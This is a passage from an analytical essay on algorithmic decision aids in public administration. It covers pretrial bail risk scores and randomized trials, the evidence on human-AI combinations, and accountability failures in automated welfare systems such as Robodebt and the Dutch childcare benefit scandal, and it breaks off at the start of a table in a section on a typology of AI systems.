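An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 people, and 18 of them commit a crime. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 14 commit a crime. Researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can let an algorithm pick the ten riskiest to detain. If six of those ten committed a crime, the remaining 80 would include 12 people who did, compared with 14 among the 80 the strict judge released.

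In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They also found that such gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

These very large effects come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes the decisions, so they show what software might achieve alone, not what judges would do with its advice. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as racial inequity or violent crime in particular. A judge who jails fewer young parents than the algorithm would may be pursuing a different goal, but this would count as a mistake in the comparison.

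Another study suggests that some of the judges' errors are real. According to Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The estimate doesn't show whether an algorithm's score would lead them to correct these mistakes.

### Kentucky's judges and the score

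Kentucky provides an early test of whether algorithmic advice improves decisions. The state has used some kind of pretrial scoring since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson, an American law professor, wrote that despite heated argument there was "virtually no evidence" on how such tools affected jailing, crime or racial disparities. She then compared Kentucky's bail decisions before and after the 2011 requirement.

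The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people whom judges released without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among people with low or moderate scores. But by the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges "going back to their prior ways".

A study like this can't rule out that something else changed in Kentucky at the same time. Release without bail is also a narrower measure than release, because some people pay their bail and go home. Still, an effect that fades this much is very different from the gains in the New York simulation, which would require judges to follow the algorithm permanently.

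Like Kentucky, Virginia hoped risk assessment would reduce its jail and prison populations. It piloted risk assessment in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002. In the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that many judges in both states ignored the recommendations.

A recommendation can also change decisions without giving the judge new information. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) uses a natural experiment in Kentucky in which judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the underlying predictions stayed the same. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40%. For example, if judges would have been lenient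 in 50 of 100 such cases without the recommendation, they would be lenient in 65 to 70 with it.

Albright suggests that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who then commits a robbery, she can point out that the algorithm recommended release. This protection may be useful where fear of blame makes judges too strict, but a bad recommendation would provide it just as well. An office whose staff start to follow advice more often therefore can't conclude that they have become better informed.

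Albright's finding is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's. Judges can ignore most recommendations and still let one decide a case they were unsure about.

### Judges who do worse when they override

If judges often depart from the recommendations, the value of a score depends on whether their reasons are good. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, measures this for bail decisions in a US city. The data begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the NBER, an American economic research organisation.

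A fair comparison has to allow for judges who are stricter than the algorithm. If the algorithm would release 80 of 100 people and a judge releases 70, the judge will probably see fewer crimes simply because fewer people are free to commit them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm could have achieved by releasing the same share of people. On this measure, a judge does better only by choosing the right people to release, not by being stricter or more lenient.

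*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so some judges notice things the algorithm misses. A court that banned overrides would lose these judges' contribution, but it would gain more from stopping the other 90%, as long as it cared only about the outcome the algorithm predicts.

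A court would ideally keep only the good overrides, but it would first have to identify the judges who make them. That takes many cases per judge, and a judge who does well in one kind of case may do badly in another. A small county with a handful of judges probably couldn't identify the best 10%.

Public pressure doesn't seem to improve how judges use algorithmic advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three economists, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions appear to have done little for public safety. The temporary increase also fits Albright's suggestion that judges use recommendations to protect themselves from blame.

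### The Dane County trial

All of these studies had to work around the lack of randomly assigned scores. But from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial that made the PSA and its recommendation available only in a randomly chosen half of first hearings after arrest. At these hearings, judicial officers called commissioners decided between a signature bond, which lets a person go without paying anything, and cash bail, which requires a deposit.

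*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. It compared the commissioners' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including in hearings where the commissioners hadn't seen the recommendation.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
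| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, commissioner signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Share of disagreements | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Share who got cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The commissioners agreed with the PSA somewhat more often when they could see it. But they imposed cash bail about equally often with and without it, so the advice mainly changed who got cash bail.

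Random assignment also solves part of the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the commissioners release 750 in each on signature bonds. Without the recommendation, 570 of the 750 stay out of trouble, and with it 580 do. Let N be the unknown number in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. N is about the same in both groups, because chance decided who went into which. The number of people who needlessly got cash bail is then:

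**without the recommendation: N − 570**

**with the recommendation: N − 580**

N cancels out when we subtract one from the other, so the recommendation prevented ten needless bails. It also prevented ten releases that led to new crimes, since 170 people reoffended instead of 180. The commissioners therefore made 20 fewer errors, which we can work out without knowing how many they made in total.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations didn't significantly change the overall error rate, the share of needless bails or the share of releases followed by misconduct.

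Comparing the commissioners with the PSA alone is harder, because no group of arrestees had the PSA decide for them. Where the two agreed, they would have made the same errors, and where a commissioner released someone against the PSA's advice, the outcome is known. In the first group, the comparison is therefore uncertain only for the 89 people who got cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had in such cases. Despite this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the commissioners did.

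Whether that makes the PSA worse overall depends on how bad a needless bail is compared with a release that leads to a new crime. If a needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, the commissioners did better than the PSA. Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better.

Seeing the PSA helped a commissioner only with arrestees who had the violence flag and relatively high scores for both other risks. Showing it only for them would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

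### The final results from Wisconsin

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the last report on the trial, covers two years of follow-up. It confirms that the commissioners paid some attention to the scores. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, they gave signature bonds in 45% of hearings with the PSA and 58% without it. In most of the hearings that account for the difference, they set bail of $500 or less instead.

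But 28% of the people in hearings with the PSA were involved in new criminal activity, against 27% in hearings without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found what it called suggestive evidence that the PSA widened the gap between men and women by making decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men.

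Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't distinguish risk well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. The other is that bail decisions had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave under one bail decision and not under another. If that is right, even a perfect score could have improved the results only slightly.

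According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county planned to provide the PSA for eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, when the two-year follow-up had barely begun. This seems to have done no harm, but the county could not have known that at the time.

Differences in tools, judges and methods of comparison may explain why the Dane County results seem to contradict those of Angelova and colleagues, whose algorithm outperformed most judges. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of the arrestees in Dane County, while the commissioners imposed it on about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted this severity against the PSA, whereas Angelova and colleagues would have compared the PSA and the commissioners at the same release rate. A county could reduce needless bail by changing the formula behind the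 PSA's recommendations to make them more lenient. But Griffin and colleagues suspect the deeper problem was that the PSA distinguished poorly between risky and safe people, which this change wouldn't fix.

### When two are better than the better one

Beyond bail, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments covered many tasks and groups of people and appeared between January 2020 and June 2023.

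On average, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though the difference was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. This is different from the claim in some popular accounts that combinations did worse than both people alone and AI alone. If an official gets 70% of claims right, software gets 80% right and the two together get 76% right, the combination is better than the official alone but worse than the software alone. An office could truthfully advertise that the software improved its official's decisions without mentioning that the software was more accurate on its own.

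The results differed from the average depending on the task. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where two of the researchers work, combinations of people and AI often fell short when the task was to make a decision and showed more promise in creative work. MIT Sloan adds that they tended to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI, probably because someone who is good at a task can also tell when the advice is wrong. An official who is worse than the software has to guess, and will often reject correct advice.

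Public bodies often buy software because they think it is better than their staff. If they are right, leaving the final decision to staff may reduce accuracy. They may still have good reasons to keep staff in charge, such as giving people a hearing, but then they can't defend the arrangement as augmentation.

The Dane County results don't fully fit this pattern. The commissioners did better than the PSA's recommendations, so combining the two should have helped, yet seeing the recommendations didn't measurably improve the commissioners' decisions. A small gain could have gone unnoticed in 1,891 cases. The PSA may also have added little to what the commissioners could see in the file, and advice helps a person who is already good at the task only if it contains something new. In child welfare, the experienced call workers in Allegheny County did better than this might suggest, but that study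 tested whether they caught wrong scores, not whether having scores improved their decisions.

### Old scores and newer models

Almost all of this evidence concerns narrow systems that predate the spread of today's language models. Kentucky's tool and the PSA are simple scores based on a few facts about a person. The hearings in Dane County took place between 2017 and 2019, although the best-known analysis of them appeared in 2025. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled end in mid-2023.

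Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model, Llama 3, on the Dane County cases, giving it the same inputs as the PSA and asking whether to impose cash bail. Its recommendations, like the PSA's, would have led to substantially more needless bail than the commissioners' decisions did. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The test also left out the police report, the defence's arguments and everything else said at the hearing, although the ability to use such material is the main reason to prefer a language model over a score.

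A newer model might therefore predict better, or give commissioners information that the PSA couldn't. Evidence from real cases is still scarce. In a March 2026 review, Dyevre concludes that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and calls for research on the conditions under which they could bring real improvements.

Some of the findings depend less on the technology. If only 5% of arrestees respond to bail, better advice on bail can't change the behaviour of the other 95%. A judge who follows recommendations to avoid blame may do the same with a language model, perhaps more readily, since it can write her a persuasive justification. And however good the model is, courts will never see what detained people would have done if released.

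A clear explanation from the model might help judges decide when to trust it, but it might also lead them to follow wrong advice. Only a trial comparing judges with and without the model could show which effect is larger.

### A correct prediction and a wrong decision

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan raise the more basic objection that an accurate prediction doesn't show that the decision based on it is right. If the comparisons above all measured success by how well somebody predicted misconduct, none of them would answer this objection.

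Suppose a court can demand bail from one of two people, and wants as few missed court dates as possible.

| | Chance of missing court without bail | Chance of missing court with bail |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 40% | 40% |
| Second person | 20% | 5% |

Suppose a judge uses an accurate score of two defendants' risk of missing court to decide who must pay bail. The defendant with the higher score misses court because he has no transport and works irregular shifts, so demanding money from him changes nothing. Bail would do much more to get the other defendant to court. A judge who follows the score therefore makes the wrong choice, even though the prediction is correct for both. The first defendant may need a reminder and a bus ticket, but the judge can't learn this from a score that only measures how likely he is to miss court.

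This worry applies in practice, since an estimated 5% of arrestees in Dane County respond to bail. Most arrestees there would either have missed court or offended despite bail, like the first person, or have turned up and behaved without it.

The outcome a score predicts may also be a poor stand-in for what the court cares about. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies the social-science idea of validity, the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to. A court wants to prevent crime, but a score may be based on data about rearrests. These depend partly on where the police patrol, much as fraud labels depend on where investigators looked, so even a model that predicts rearrests perfectly could misjudge the danger a person poses.

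Defenders of prediction can reply that bail decisions already rest on predictions. A judge who detains a defendant because he might flee is making a prediction, and usually no one checks how often her predictions are right. Without the score, she would have to make the same prediction with less information. If rearrest is a bad measure of crime, it is also a bad measure of judges' performance, and a judge who reads a list of past arrests relies on the same police records as the algorithm.

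This reply is strongest for the choice that Kleinberg and colleagues studied, between jail and release. Detaining the people most likely to commit crimes outside prevents those crimes, whether or not the threat of punishment would have deterred them. The reply is weaker for cash bail, which is supposed to change how people behave after they leave jail. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the value of machine learning depends on being clear about the link between predictions and decisions.

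But even with jail, a prediction can't establish how much risk justifies locking up someone who hasn't been convicted, so judges have to decide that with or without a score. Two courts could agree that a man has a 30% chance of committing a crime and disagree about whether to release him, because one gives more weight to the months he would spend in jail.

A court can learn more about the practical part of the objection by testing the decision instead of the score. For example, it could randomly choose who receives reminders and free transport, see who turns up in court, and then direct the help to the people it works for. It couldn't ethically jail people at random, so for the most serious decisions, such as detention, it would still have to rely on comparisons between strict and lenient judges.

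## Who holds discretion and who answers for the decision

When software makes a public decision, the official who has to answer for it may not be the person who exercised the discretion. A judge who detains someone signs the order, so a higher court knows whose reasoning to examine. But when software refuses a housing claim, the decision may rest on how a programmer defined "household" years earlier. The claimant can't question the programmer, who has since changed jobs, and the official who takes her call may not know the definition he chose.

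### From the counter to the code

In 2002, the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis distinguished street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy to describe how offices that decide many similar cases, such as benefit claims, tax returns and traffic fines, reach this point. They later updated the account with the legal scholar Marlies van Eck in *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), which starts from the "street-level bureaucracy" that the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described in 1980. Its officials deal with people directly. They never have time to check everything, and the rules leave gaps, so they must choose which facts to pursue and how much weight to give them.

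Dutch officials had a great deal of discretion until the end of the 1980s. Few detailed rules bound them, and no independent administrative judge reviewed their decisions. Where there were no rules, they followed office custom. Women students, for example, got smaller grants because officials assumed they could sew their own clothes.

At first, computers only printed officials' decisions. Later they supplied standard paragraphs of reasons, and then they began to calculate the decisions. The official became a "screen-level bureaucrat", who entered the facts and checked the result. In the 1990s agencies automated the data entry too, and with the internet, citizens increasingly filled in the forms themselves. This produced a "system-level bureaucracy", in which the computer decides most cases and power lies with the people who build and maintain the software.

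In the housing-benefit example, a screen-level official couldn't change the income limit, but she could leave the son off the form. In a system-level bureaucracy she loses that option, because the software takes the list of household members directly from the population register.

Zouridis and colleagues accept that much of this automation is an improvement. They think it has made large agencies faster and more equitable, and has kept individual officials' prejudices out of benefit decisions. In principle, coded rules are also easier to inspect. But in the two Dutch agencies van Eck studied, even IT experts couldn't separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, which programmers had patched and extended for years.

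### Decisions that pass between agencies

Van Eck's two case studies, on child benefit and income tax in 2015 and 2016, show how far automation had gone. When Dutch parents register a birth, the municipality's record goes to the Social Insurance Bank, whose software prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of these applications. Officials handled the rest, which involved a possible fraud risk or another country. A different agency's computers then used the result to prepare a means-tested supplement. In income tax, software decided about 90% of the 11 million annual returns, and the incomes it established went into a national database that other agencies relied on.

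One wrong entry can therefore affect several decisions, even though each agency correctly applies its own rules to the data it received. The agencies expected citizens to find such mistakes on their pre-filled forms. Even when citizens did, the software couldn't always undo a decision retroactively, and sometimes the only technical solution was to add a note that the old entry was wrong.

Currie and Stewart describe a Dutch court case in *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*. An agency charged a family for three months of elder care that they hadn't received, and the family challenged the agency in court. The judge ruled that the agency wasn't at fault because it had acted on incorrect information that another public body had sent automatically.

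Discretion had also spread to people who never saw a case. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines let a small group of developers propose new applications and links between databases. Data analysts at the tax authority looked for patterns that suggested which returns deserved a closer check. A minister or senior manager still had to approve each change, so the formal chain of authority was intact. But a manager who approves a link between two databases may not realise that it changes what counts as income, in which case the developer has effectively made that decision.

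Zouridis and colleagues limit their claim to agencies that make large numbers of routine decisions. They say researchers had not yet systematically examined whether democratic control of developers had become stricter.

### Caseworkers who kept some of their discretion

Other studies found that officials kept more discretion than the term "system-level" suggests. Jorna and Wagenaar, cited by Zouridis and colleagues, found that Dutch officials could still interpret rules and make choices after automation, but that the software concealed this. Lawyers and managers who used to talk to caseworkers now read reports. This may harm accountability more than transferring discretion to programmers would, because officials still make choices that nobody above them can see.

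Officials can also take discretion back. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) describes welfare software in Ontario that was meant to curb caseworkers whom the authorities considered too generous. The caseworkers developed complicated workarounds and regained much of their discretion. If a menu has no option that fits a family, a caseworker can pick the one that produces the right payment. The family may get a fair result, but the file then contains a false statement, and the next official who opens it won't know why.

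Germany's ALLEGRO left discretion in place more openly. The federal employment agency introduced this software in 2014 to calculate the country's basic unemployment benefit. Well and colleagues found that caseworkers still entered the facts, some of which required judgement, such as whether an applicant's flat was too large or too valuable for her to keep, or whether someone she lived with should support her. The software then calculated the benefit, and the caseworker checked the result, sometimes with a colleague. Caseworkers also decided whether to cut someone's benefit for missing appointments. An official at the agency said that, "for now", there was "no end-to-end automation".

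Twelve years after Bovens and Zouridis described system-level bureaucracy, Germany had built a new system for screen-level bureaucrats. Claimants didn't necessarily benefit. The two whom Well and colleagues interviewed said documents had gone missing and staff had pressed them not to apply for support they were entitled to. The study shows that caseworkers kept some discretion, but it rests on only six interviews. It doesn't show how much discretion the developers had, because the agency didn't make them available.

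In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, Putri and Syahrina review 21 case studies published between 2020 and 2025 and conclude that automation reduced discretion most in employment services and least in policing. This is plausible, since employment offices can standardise their categories more easily than police can standardise the situations they encounter on patrol. But only four of the studies concerned employment services, and only one concerned policing. Discretion also varies between countries within the same field. Bednarz and Zalnieriute report that Australian caseworkers have little scope to change the result of the tool that profiles jobseekers, whereas German, Swiss, Greek and Slovenian caseworkers remain in control.

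### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed officials from a step where they had been useful. Unemployment and student benefits depended by law on income in each fortnight, so the timing of earnings mattered. The government compared the yearly income in tax records with what people had reported to the benefits agency. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply pay details, the software spread their income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

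Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the second half, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software averages her income over the year's 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

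| For each fortnight on benefit | Her real income | The averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over the 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayments add up to a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but she and someone who worked all year and concealed it could both have a yearly total of A$26,000, so the total alone can't show that either of them owes money.

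The government had to establish that a debt existed before it could lawfully demand repayment. Under Robodebt, welfare recipients instead had to prove that they didn't owe the money, often with payslips from several years earlier. If an employer had closed, or the letter had gone to an old address, the debt calculated from average income stood. Officials had the power to get pay records from employers and had used it before, but doing so for every case would have cost much of what the scheme was supposed to save. Bednarz and Zalnieriute contrast this with a Swedish student support programme, where case officers explained differences in yearly income and gave students an immediate chance to correct the data.

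In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement between the government and the people it had pursued. He put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had repaid a total of about A$751 million. He called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and said its failings should have been obvious to the senior officials in charge and to the responsible minister at different points.

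The ordinary safeguards did little. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute, the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions corrected only 0.05% of the debts, because few people had the resources to take their case that far. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't comply with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 omitted this advice. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask the obvious question about the law. He rejected the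 finding. In a sealed chapter, the Commission referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax authority began using a model in 2013 to score applications for the risk that they were wrong, and officials examined those with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, describes how the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The officials knew that an application had a high score but not why. An official in this position can check the papers but can't tell whether the suspicion is reasonable, and she may take a missing signature as confirmation.

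The tax authority demanded a whole year's allowance back because of its "all or nothing" reading of the law, not because of the model. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that reading until October 2019. Officials also did not always need a model to find suspects. In some investigations, they suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped the allowances of the parents who used it. In one case, this affected hundreds of families.

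The two scandals went wrong at different steps. In Australia, the software produced false overpayments. In the Netherlands, software helped select which families to examine, and officials then applied a harsh rule to those families. If the Dutch officials had known why the model flagged a family, some might have objected to the use of nationality, but the official reading of the law would still have required them to demand the full amount.

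More people shared responsibility in the Dutch case, too. The parliamentary committee that investigated it in 2020 criticised ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding the way it was applied. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using data on nationality. Such a fine comes out of public money, so it does little to single out the people who made the choices.

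### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. When the valve stuck open, the operators therefore thought it was shut, and much of the blame fell on them instead of on the panel's design.

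An official who approves a wrong refusal can end up in the same position. Her name is on the letter, and the manual says that she makes the decision. But if she had five minutes and a screen that showed only a total income, her managers and the developers made the choices that mattered. Her signature protects the managers and developers as long as an investigator asks only who approved the refusal. The investigator should also ask what she could see and what would have happened to her if she had declined to sign.

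When an agency removes the official who made a decision, no official is left to answer for mistakes, and the claimant may bear the consequences. In 2013, Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, replacing about 400 employees who had reviewed claims. Well and colleagues recount that the system wrote to people it suspected and gave them ten days to reply. If they didn't reply, or the system rejected their answer, it could stop their benefits, take part of their wages and seize their tax refunds. About 92% of appeals against it succeeded. The error rate may have been lower among people who didn't appeal, since those with the strongest cases had the most reason to, but a fraud system that loses nine in ten appeals is indefensible. Claimants sued both the agency and the private firms that had designed the system, and each could blame the other.

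Elish's idea is a warning about a common pattern, but blame doesn't always stay with low-level staff. In Australia, the Royal Commission traced blame to a former prime minister and several senior officials. The Commission could do this because it had the power to compel witnesses and documents, which an ordinary claimant lacks.

### What a visa applicant can find out

Canada has built more safeguards around the software it uses for visitor-visa applications from abroad. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied the immigration department's published assessment of this system and an expert review of it in *Is This Not Enough?*. The software sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether these people are admissible, and only officers can refuse anyone. To avoid swaying officers, the department doesn't show them the sorting rules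 or the system's analysis.

This arrangement protects the officer's judgement but limits what she can explain. She can answer for the refusal, but if the applicant asks why his file took the slower route, she won't know, and somebody else would have to answer for the sorting.

The public can learn quite a lot about the department's procedures. The assessment rates the system's impact as moderate, at level II of four, and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It mentions bias tests, records of changes and logs of overrides, but repeatedly notes that the documents aren't public. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a longer explanation. Expert reviewers praised the model for using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. They also recommended trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was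 easier to explain. Yet the department hasn't explained the model to applicants, and the assessment gives little detail about which facts the model uses or what makes an application complex.

To see how applicants coped, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums, of which about 5% clearly concerned visitor visas. One poster said a friend had needed a transit visa for a stopover of about four hours. He had declared C$1,500 for it but was refused on the grounds that his finances were insufficient. The poster asked whether that amount really wasn't enough. Others discussed which documents prove that someone will go home, whether an American visa helps, and whether families should apply together. One woman had applied for her parents to visit while she was pregnant, and worried that a second refusal would harm later applications.

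Das and colleagues describe three imbalances. The department knows the criteria, but applicants have to guess them. Applicants believe their nationality affects how the system treats them, but the assessment hardly discusses this. The assessment also counts a reversible decision as a moderate harm, though a visa that arrives after the birth is of little use to the family.

The posts are weak evidence about the software. People who post on Reddit may have had unusually bad experiences, and their accounts don't show how the system sorted their applications. Officers wrote the refusals that puzzled them most, and immigration lawyers had already complained about generic refusals from officers who used Chinook, the department's spreadsheet tool for summarising files. So the man in transit needs a better explanation from an officer before he needs one of how the model sorted his application. He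 can apply again with a larger bank balance or ask the Federal Court to review the refusal, but he can hardly contest the sorting without knowing its result.

Telling applicants how much money they need would help them more than publishing the decision tree. It would also tempt some of them to borrow the money briefly to qualify, which gives the department a reason to stay vague.

### What Danish officials hoped for and feared

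Officials see some of these problems themselves. Between July 2018 and April 2019, Røhl asked his 43 Danish insiders how automated decisions affected good administration, the rules and norms meant to make decisions correct and legitimate. He grouped their answers under six values.

| Value | Opportunities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Carefulness | Fewer errors, equal treatment | Poor data, too little room for discretion that the law requires |
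| Respect for individual rights | Fewer officials see personal data | Surveillance of whole groups |
| Professionalism | Faster work that managers can monitor | Staff who can't judge the data, too much authority for IT suppliers |
| Trustworthiness | Predictable, impartial decisions | Decisions that officials can't explain |
| Responsiveness | More feedback from users | Less contact with officials, poor handling of unusual cases |
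| Empowerment | Automatic advice for each person | Exclusion of people who struggle with digital services |

The interviewees' answers suggest that automation can improve carefulness the most, but that it also poses the greatest threat to individual rights and responsiveness. Many thought paper-based decisions had been full of errors. The interviewees made little distinction between software that helps an official and software that decides alone, which suggests that keeping an official in the process wouldn't by itself have removed their worries.

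One policymaker recalled that the designers of a scheme to reward people for taking jobs had based its calculations on the national income register, although they knew it was sometimes wrong. That was a decision about how many people the state would pay incorrectly, and it may have been sensible if checking every income was too expensive. But the people affected had no way of knowing about it.

Røhl interviewed policymakers, managers and consultants, but no citizens or junior officials. His interviewees therefore knew a lot about how agencies choose and run these systems, but less about what it is like to dispute a system's output. He concluded that the risks tend to arise unless managers prevent them, while the benefits require managers' active attention.

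### Managers who thought someone else was responsible

A later study by Røhl and a colleague suggests that managers often don't pay this attention. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) examined Danish sickness benefits, services that help people return to work after illness, farm subsidies and property valuations. In three of these areas, software made 70% to 80% of the decisions alone. In all four, it was unclear who was formally responsible for the decisions. Managers tended to believe the IT unit was, and the researchers found no official document that divided the responsibility. One head of department said he struggled to oversee decisions the software had made, and wondered whether he had to.

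The same managers received many figures on how many cases their staff had finished. They could have noticed a backlog within a day and still missed a rule that was wrong in every case.

Sometimes a change made outside the agency caused the error. Danish sickness benefits depend on salary data from the tax authorities, who label each type of pay with a code. When the tax authorities changed the codes without clear warning, the benefit software could receive missing or incorrect salary data and calculate the wrong amount. The tax official who changed the codes had no reason to think about sick employees, and the benefits manager responsible for the payments didn't know about the change.

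### A wrong rule and the people behind it

Automation was only part of the problem in these cases. Australian officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before Robodebt, and a debt based only on such an average was unlawful whether a person or a computer calculated it. Automation mattered because it increased the scale. Officials had examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask an employer when something looked odd. At its height, Robodebt sent out about 20,000 letters a week.

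Ministers and department heads had adopted Robodebt and had authority over its rule. The scheme survived because they could ignore lawyers' warnings about it for years without consequences. The Danish sickness-benefit case comes closer to having nobody in charge of the rule, since no one person was responsible for both the salary codes and the payments that depended on them.

Agencies could give every automated rule a named owner who would have to confirm its legal basis, would see how often appeals succeed, and could stop the letters. The Danish farm-subsidy agency did part of this. It formed small teams of lawyers, IT staff and people who knew how the decisions worked, and made each team responsible for one part of the software. The agency's head was enthusiastic because the team that wrote the legal guidance also configured the system. Roehl and Crompvoets found that the agency still had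 difficulty foreseeing the effects of small changes, but it was the only body they studied whose top management seemed to have tried to deal with them.

An owner without enough staff to check the software would be another moral crumple zone. The owner would also need a duty to act on evidence that the rule is wrong. From 2017, members of the Australian tribunal ruled in individual cases that an averaged income didn't prove a debt. An appeal would have brought a public ruling on the method, but the department didn't appeal and went on averaging everyone else's income. If the owner of the rule had been required to appeal or stop using it, Robodebt might have ended more than two years earlier.

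## Whether the kind of system matters, or only its role

A manager responsible for Robodebt's averaging rule could have understood it in minutes, whereas one responsible for a language model can't look up why it left a sentence out of a summary. Scholars disagree about how much this difference matters. Some classify systems by their role in a decision, as Røhl's scale does, and others by how they work.

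*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* argues that a technical difference between two systems matters if it changes how they affect a public value, such as whether anyone can explain a decision or answer for it. By this test, it doesn't matter whether a fraud score comes from a random forest or a neural network, since people can't follow the workings of either. But software that "suggests" a decision might produce one number or several paragraphs of text, and that difference matters even though a scale based on roles can miss it.

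### Five kinds of system

Four questions can separate the typology's five classes. Did people write the decision rules, or did the system learn them from data? If it learned them, can an expert still inspect them? If not, did its developers train it for this task or for general use? And does a general-purpose system only respond to requests, or pursue a goal through a series of actions?

In the housing-benefit office, the answers would affect what each person could examine.

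| Class | The official | An auditor | The claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Can see which rule applied and why | Can read the code and test its effects | Can dispute the rule or the facts |
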